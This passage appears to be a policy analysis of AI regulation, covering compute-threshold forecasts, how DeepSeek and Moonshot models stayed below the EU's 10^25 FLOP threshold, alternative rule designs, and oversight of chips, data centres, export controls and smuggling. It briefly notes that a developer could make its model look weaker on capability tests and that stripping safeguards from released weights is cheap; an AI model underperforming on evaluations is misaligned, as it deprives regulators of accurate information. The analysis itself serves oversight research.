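The simulation also requires a figure for the largest model's training compute. Kumar and Manning set it using the **largest model share**, the fraction of a year's training compute that goes into the largest model. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020 and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022. The share limits how many developers can train a model that large. At most two can if the share is 50%, and at most 20 can if it is 5%.

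Suppose developers use 10^30 operations on training in a year, and 90% of that goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest model accounts for 50% of the year's total, it takes 5×10^29 operations and a typical model in that range takes about 1.6×10^29, so the range contains five or six models. If the largest accounts for 5%, each model takes a tenth as many operations and the range contains about 56.

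Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the top, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. They therefore favoured lower shares, centred on about 16%, which leaves room for six developers. If they had treated all shares from 5% to 50% as equally likely, their median forecast for 2028 would have been 137 models above 10^25 instead of 165. Inflection has since stopped competing at the frontier, and Mistral has fallen well behind. The forecast depends on how many companies can train at the top, regardless of which companies they are.

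### The forecast and the count so far

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and released by about mid-2025. The forecast has a median of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is almost exactly on track. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed the threshold, and if all of them do, the forecast was too low.

This is a better test than the one in the paper, because Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, the same years they used to build it. Their results are also sensitive to how compute is divided among models. If smaller models use a much larger share of compute than they did in the past, the 2028 median rises to 359.

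Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Its alternative scenarios range from 10 to 80. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's data on notable models, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. Both probably miss some lesser-known models.

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On the median forecast, there would be about two models per staff member by the end of 2026. Not all of those models are on sale in the EU, but the number will keep growing.

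The threshold also matches the frontier only loosely. The list's 33 models come from 12 developers, with 19 of the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The other developers include Saudi Aramco, an oil company that has never been near the frontier. Alibaba was in the frontier group in August 2025 but has no model on the list, though some of its models may be among the 22 uncertain cases.

### How DeepSeek stayed below the threshold

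Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, by the standard estimate from its parameters and training tokens. DeepSeek could have trained the same model on three times as many tokens, 45 trillion, before reaching the threshold.

The next table compares both models with six that were available when R1 came out in January 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of compute.

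| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | 126.2 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6×10^25 | 126.5 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.8×10^25 | 128.8 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 | 129.0 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6×10^25 | 130.0 | Yes |
| Grok-2 | 3.0×10^25 | 130.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4×10^24 | 133.1 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0×10^24 | 139.7 | No |

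R1 ranked second on the index, behind OpenAI's o1. If the EU's rules had already applied, the threshold would have covered all six weaker models and missed both of DeepSeek's. The compute estimates for closed models are rough, and those that Epoch AI infers from benchmark scores are typically off by a factor of about two. Even so, most of the six would probably stay above the threshold. The DeepSeek figures are more reliable because the company published the model's size and token count.

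Moonshot is a similar case to DeepSeek. It reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, which gives about 3.0×10^24 FLOP by the same method. The reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, was close enough to the leader in November 2025 to join the frontier group. Unless the reasoning training took more than twice as much compute as the original run, its total training compute was also below 10^25 FLOP.

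Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons' reporters that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", while large numbers of models were probably already above the threshold. Fixing these two problems would require opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it would exclude many less capable models but leave DeepSeek further below it. Lowering it enough to include DeepSeek would also bring in far more models. In 2023, for example, 19 notable models exceeded 10^24 and only four exceeded 10^25.

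### What training compute leaves out

Within about a month of R1's release, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) named distillation and reinforcement learning among the methods that undermine a compute threshold.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. The EU counts the compute used to generate training data, but this is far less than the compute used to train the original model. Anthropic says three Chinese developers collected 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and the model used 200 billion parameters per token, then at two operations per parameter, generating the answers took about 1.3×10^22 operations, or about a thousandth of the EU threshold. The exchange length and model size are assumptions, but even figures ten times larger would leave the total well below the threshold.

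Later training can add a lot of capability with little compute, as it did when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1. The EU and California both count these later stages, so DeepSeek could not have escaped a threshold by splitting the work into two steps. But there is a gap when a different company does the second step. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An outside company that turned V3 into R1 would have stayed under that limit.

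**Compute at the time of use** doesn't count toward the thresholds. GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses more compute for each answer, scored about 1.8 points higher on the index than the standard GPT-5.2, roughly the typical margin between successive leaders. A user who runs an open-weight model for longer can get a similar benefit without anyone training a new model.

### Three ways to repair the rules

Kumar and Manning examine a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, which a regulator could update every three months. The number of new models above this threshold would stay roughly stable as compute grows. It would not stay stable if many more developers could train models close to the largest in compute, because the number of such models depends on the largest model share.

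In January 2025 the largest known training run was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5×10^25 FLOP. A moving threshold would have stood at a tenth of that, 5×10^24, just above the compute used to train R1. A month later xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates used 4.6×10^26 FLOP. At the next update the threshold would have risen ninefold, exempting any new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. xAI has never led the index, but its release of Grok 3 would have determined which of its rivals had legal duties.

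The threshold would also keep rising while older models stayed in use. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall below the threshold in about 17 months. A rising threshold makes sense if danger depends on being ahead of everyone else, but less so for help with biological weapons, which doesn't become safer when a rival trains a larger model.

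The EU can already use capability tests, because it may designate a model whatever its training compute. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists parameters, training data and compute first, but the Commission can also consider benchmark results and the number of users. Pinsent Masons thought the Commission would very probably consider DeepSeek for designation.

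A capability test would have covered DeepSeek in December 2024, when V3 entered the frontier group. But the group's membership changes from week to week, so a legal duty would have to last for a fixed period after a developer qualified, perhaps a year or two. Otherwise companies would keep moving in and out of regulation.

The result also depends on who runs the tests. DeepSeek's own results for V4-Pro put it much closer to the frontier than the US government's tests did. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could instead make its model look weaker. Secret tests, which the American review of August 2026 allows, leave companies unsure whether their models qualify. Independent tests would avoid some of these problems but create more work for a small office.

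Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that regulation should target companies instead of individual models. They reasoned that many dangers come from how a company guards its models and uses them internally, and that those practices affect every model it builds. A regulator could require security and internal oversight from any company that spends, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

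New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, as well as some models distilled from those models. The state later replaced the spending test with a revenue test.

Revenue is easier to check but is a weaker indicator of what a company is building. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was about a fifth of the $500 million limit, but its losses in the first half of that year imply costs of around $370 million in six months. A spending threshold of $500 million a year would probably have included Z.ai, and one of $1 billion would not.

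### A newcomer, a merger and a foreign open-weight model

| Rule | Newcomer | Merger | Open-weight model from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Covers xAI's Grok-2, misses DeepSeek-R1 | Duties pass to the model's new owner | Covers large models offered in the EU, misses efficient ones |
| Moving threshold | Covers only newcomers with very large runs | Pooled chips can raise the threshold for everyone else | More likely to miss an efficient model as the threshold rises |
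| Capability test | Covers R1, but only once there is a model to test | Duties pass to the new owner | Anyone can test the weights, usually after release |
| Spending level | Can apply before the first model, but misses a cheap developer | Counts the combined company | Needs reliable accounts from a foreign company |

A newcomer that doesn't sell its models is the hardest for the EU to regulate, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market. If Discovery Loop, the start-up founded by Google's former chief scientist, used its models only to run its own experiments, it could train one with well over 10^25 floating-point operations without the model meeting that definition. California's threshold would cover that training run, but the strictest duties would not apply until the company's revenue passed $500 million, which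 could take years if it had no products. A rule based on spending would work better here, provided it counted computing power that an investor supplied instead of cash.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI shows why legal duties survive a merger better than voluntary ones. Whoever offers Grok in the EU has to follow the AI Act. The Commission still lists xAI as the signatory of the safety chapter in the code of practice. SpaceX could withdraw from the code, but the Act's duties would still apply. California's revenue test includes companies under common ownership, so SpaceX can't avoid it by keeping the AI business in a small subsidiary.

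A compute rule would be harder to apply to Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff, because the old models stayed behind. Inflection would have remained responsible for Inflection-2, which was trained with about 10^25 FLOP. The rule would cover the team's new work only when Microsoft trained another large model, whereas a spending rule would cover it from the first day because Microsoft was already spending far more than any plausible limit.

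No choice of threshold solves the problem of foreign open-weight models, because a fine or a sales ban doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded. The Act's recitals acknowledge that compliance may be harder to secure after an open release, which is why early notice matters most for these models. A developer whose model is below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to give that notice, and if the Commission designates the model later, the resulting duties begin after people have downloaded it.

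The EU could narrow this gap by requiring early notice from any developer that had recently released a model close to the frontier, however much compute its next model used. DeepSeek would have come under such a rule when it released V3, 25 days before R1. The rule would not have stopped V3, and a developer with no customers or staff in Europe might ignore it. The regulator would then need another way to learn about that developer's next training run.

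## Oversight through chips and data centres

A company that rents out thousands of AI chips can learn of a large training run months before outsiders can test the model. Even an unknown developer needs chips, electricity and a building, so oversight of suppliers could keep working when the developers change. The set of firms that make the chips has changed very little since 2023, but new data-centre companies appear more easily. Current rules also control which countries get chips without requiring anyone to use them safely.

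### From chip factories to laboratories

| Stage | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | The only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which etch the finest features |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three companies make most of it |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia's designs provide over 66% of AI computing power |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan |
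| Ownership | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Five companies own 71% of AI computing power |
| Frontier development | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Five laboratories use about 30% |

The first four rows follow Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The ownership share is for the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The last row compares the laboratories' use in December 2025 with the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured by its peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

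Nvidia has growing competition, so a regulator that tracked only Nvidia's sales would miss many AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s and twice the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has also begun shipping a chip for OpenAI and is working with two investment firms on more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

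The new designs still depend on TSMC and the same memory makers. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and fast memory in 2025. A newcomer that designed its own chip would have to compete with them for both, so TSMC and the memory makers are better places to count chips than any one designer.

### What a newcomer would have to match

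Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading American laboratories had in December 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
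| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. Its computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. In 2025, it used roughly half of its total for research and training and the rest to serve customers.

To match SpaceXAI, a newcomer would have needed about 3% of the world's AI computing power. That much capacity in H100s would cost $21 billion at their release price of $34,000 each, though newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Based on OpenAI's figures, each H100-equivalent needs about 1.1 kilowatts, so the newcomer would also need some 670 megawatts, enough for half a million American homes. Matching OpenAI would be even harder, because it will have about seven million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if its computing power quadruples again that year.

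A newcomer can rent computing capacity instead of building its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. When a developer rents, the data centre's owner is the first outsider to know how many chips the developer has and for how long.

But all of the five largest chip owners except Oracle develop their own general-purpose models. Google holds about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If these companies decided which newcomers were safe enough to serve, they would be judging their rivals. They would have less power to exclude anyone if they only reported large customers to a regulator and the regulator decided.

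### Which tools are in force

| Tool | How it works | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Sellers need US permission to ship advanced chips to China and some other countries | In force since October 2022, with frequent changes |
| Limits on machines and memory | The US and its allies restrict what Chinese chip factories can buy | In force |
| Customer checks | Data centres, chip factories and exporters must find out who owns or controls their customers | In force, with wider duties since 19 November 2026 |
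| Reports on large clusters | Owners tell the government about any large group of chips | No general US duty; reports on some exports only |
| Location checks | A chip proves roughly where it is | Proposed |

Washington tightened its 2022 chip export controls in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and loosened them later that year. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It limits shipments of a product to China to half of what US customers receive, and requires the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users. If US customers took a million H200s, China could get up to 500,000. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those 500,000 chips would add about a quarter to China's current computing power.

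A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals by companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides these companies with a "significant volume" of computing.

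Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

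The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption is only as reliable as the checks on what a data centre runs.

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters, but Donald Trump revoked it. The November rule introduces a much narrower reporting duty. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American company and the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

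Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supports chip-tracking technology, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). In one design for checking a chip's location, a server in a known place sends the chip a request and times its signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that someone had moved a chip to another continent, but it can't identify a customer who uses the chip over the internet.

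None of the measures in force depends on what a model can do. xAI needed no export licence for its Memphis data centre because it is an American company building in the United States, and its weak safety practices made no difference. Congress could change this without a treaty, because Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A law could require the owners of large clusters to report them, or to rent them only to developers with a published safety framework. Such a law would cover a new American developer from its first large rental.

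### Smuggling and renting abroad

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. He said the chips are hard to trace because Nvidia sells them to computer makers, which build them into larger systems and sell those to data centres and cloud providers (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*).

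Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total and slightly more than SpaceXAI had. No Chinese developer is known to have had nearly that many, but the total would be enough for several frontier projects.

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, draws on reporting by The New York Times to reconstruct its rise:

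1. In October 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate.
2. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore company. Within four days Megaspeed had become a certified Nvidia cloud provider.
3. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.
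4. Alibaba agreed to become its main customer. Megaspeed then raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips, which needed no licence because on paper it was a Singapore business.
5. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying it.

Megaspeed shows a weakness in the argument for overseeing AI through suppliers. It went from an almost empty company to a large owner of chips within a short time, whereas nobody could set up a rival to TSMC in a few weeks. Regulators who rely on data centres therefore have to keep up with turnover among data centres as well as among developers. A frontier developer such as Alibaba could use this kind of supplier without importing any chips itself.

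The November rule addresses the Megaspeed route by requiring suppliers to look at ultimate ownership and remote customers. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. McGuire points to another gap in American controls, which don't stop Chinese firms in the United States from buying advanced chips. Megaspeed's suppliers included Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Congress still doesn't know how many chips Megaspeed received, because Huang gave the senators no clear figure.

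### Whether the controls have slowed China

The Chinese lag before and after the controls can't be compared cleanly, because the controls began in October 2022, five months before GPT-4, and Epoch AI's 2023 data on Chinese models start after the controls began. The lag at release fell from 13.8 months for DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 to 4.4 months for Kimi K3 in July 2026, despite several rounds of tighter controls. The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from getting close to the frontier, but they may have kept the lag longer than it would otherwise have been.

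Controls also take years to take full effect, because developers keep using the chips they already own. Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s, from the H100's 2022 generation, until October 2023. If the median held for those chips, they would drop out of frontier training in about 2026, and the shortage should become more visible from now on unless smuggling and rentals fill the gap.

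The effect on the quantity of chips is clearer. About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a Chinese total of around two million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

Opponents of the controls argue that these restrictions push China to build its own supply chain, and there is some evidence for this. Huawei set up separate manufacturing for its Ascend chips after the controls cut off its access to TSMC, and these chips made up about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 213 research papers that cite the Ascend 910 in 2026, up from 137 the year before, although Nvidia still dominates. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

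Memory is one constraint on Chinese chip production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* estimates that Samsung shipped seven million stacks of fast memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new controls closed that market. Chinese chipmakers could use such a stockpile for a while but would then have to make the memory themselves. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would tighten the limits further by banning exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, an older type than the extreme ultraviolet ones.

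A different objection, from MacroPolo's *AI Chips Key Takeaways*, is that losing Chinese customers would leave Western chip firms with less money for research. That argument is weaker while AI companies want more chips than the industry can make, since another customer will usually buy the chips that China can't.

So far the export controls seem to have limited China's chip supply more than they have helped it. But if Huawei does catch up, oversight would weaken even with a modest number of Chinese chips. Developers that buy American chips under licence have to accept conditions and answer questions about their users, but American checks don't reach those that train on Huawei chips in China, where only Beijing could impose similar ones.

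### Small training runs and released weights

A supplier can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the time they run. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply about 3.3×10^14 useful operations a second from each chip. At that rate, a 90-day run would need:

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 1,300 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2×10^24 | 1,600 |
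| The EU's threshold | 10^25 | 3,900 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10^25 | 26,000 |
| California's threshold | 10^26 | 39,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 200,000 |

Any data-centre owner would notice a request for 200,000 chips but would treat one for 1,600 as ordinary business. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4 took about 120 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, yet it scored only 2.4 points higher in the same data and 0.8 points higher in the September 2026 scores. A reporting threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would have covered Grok 4 but missed Kimi K2 Thinking, which was almost as capable.

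Even under the November rule's low limit, a Chinese company could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months on 760 rented H100s. The earlier research needed more chips, but High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100s was equivalent to only about 3,200 H100s, or half a percent of SpaceXAI's 2025 total. Chip records also don't show whether a developer is distilling a rival's model.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, misuse needs very little hardware. The House committees say that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent eight chips for a week or two, and no supplier would have a reason to ask what they were for.
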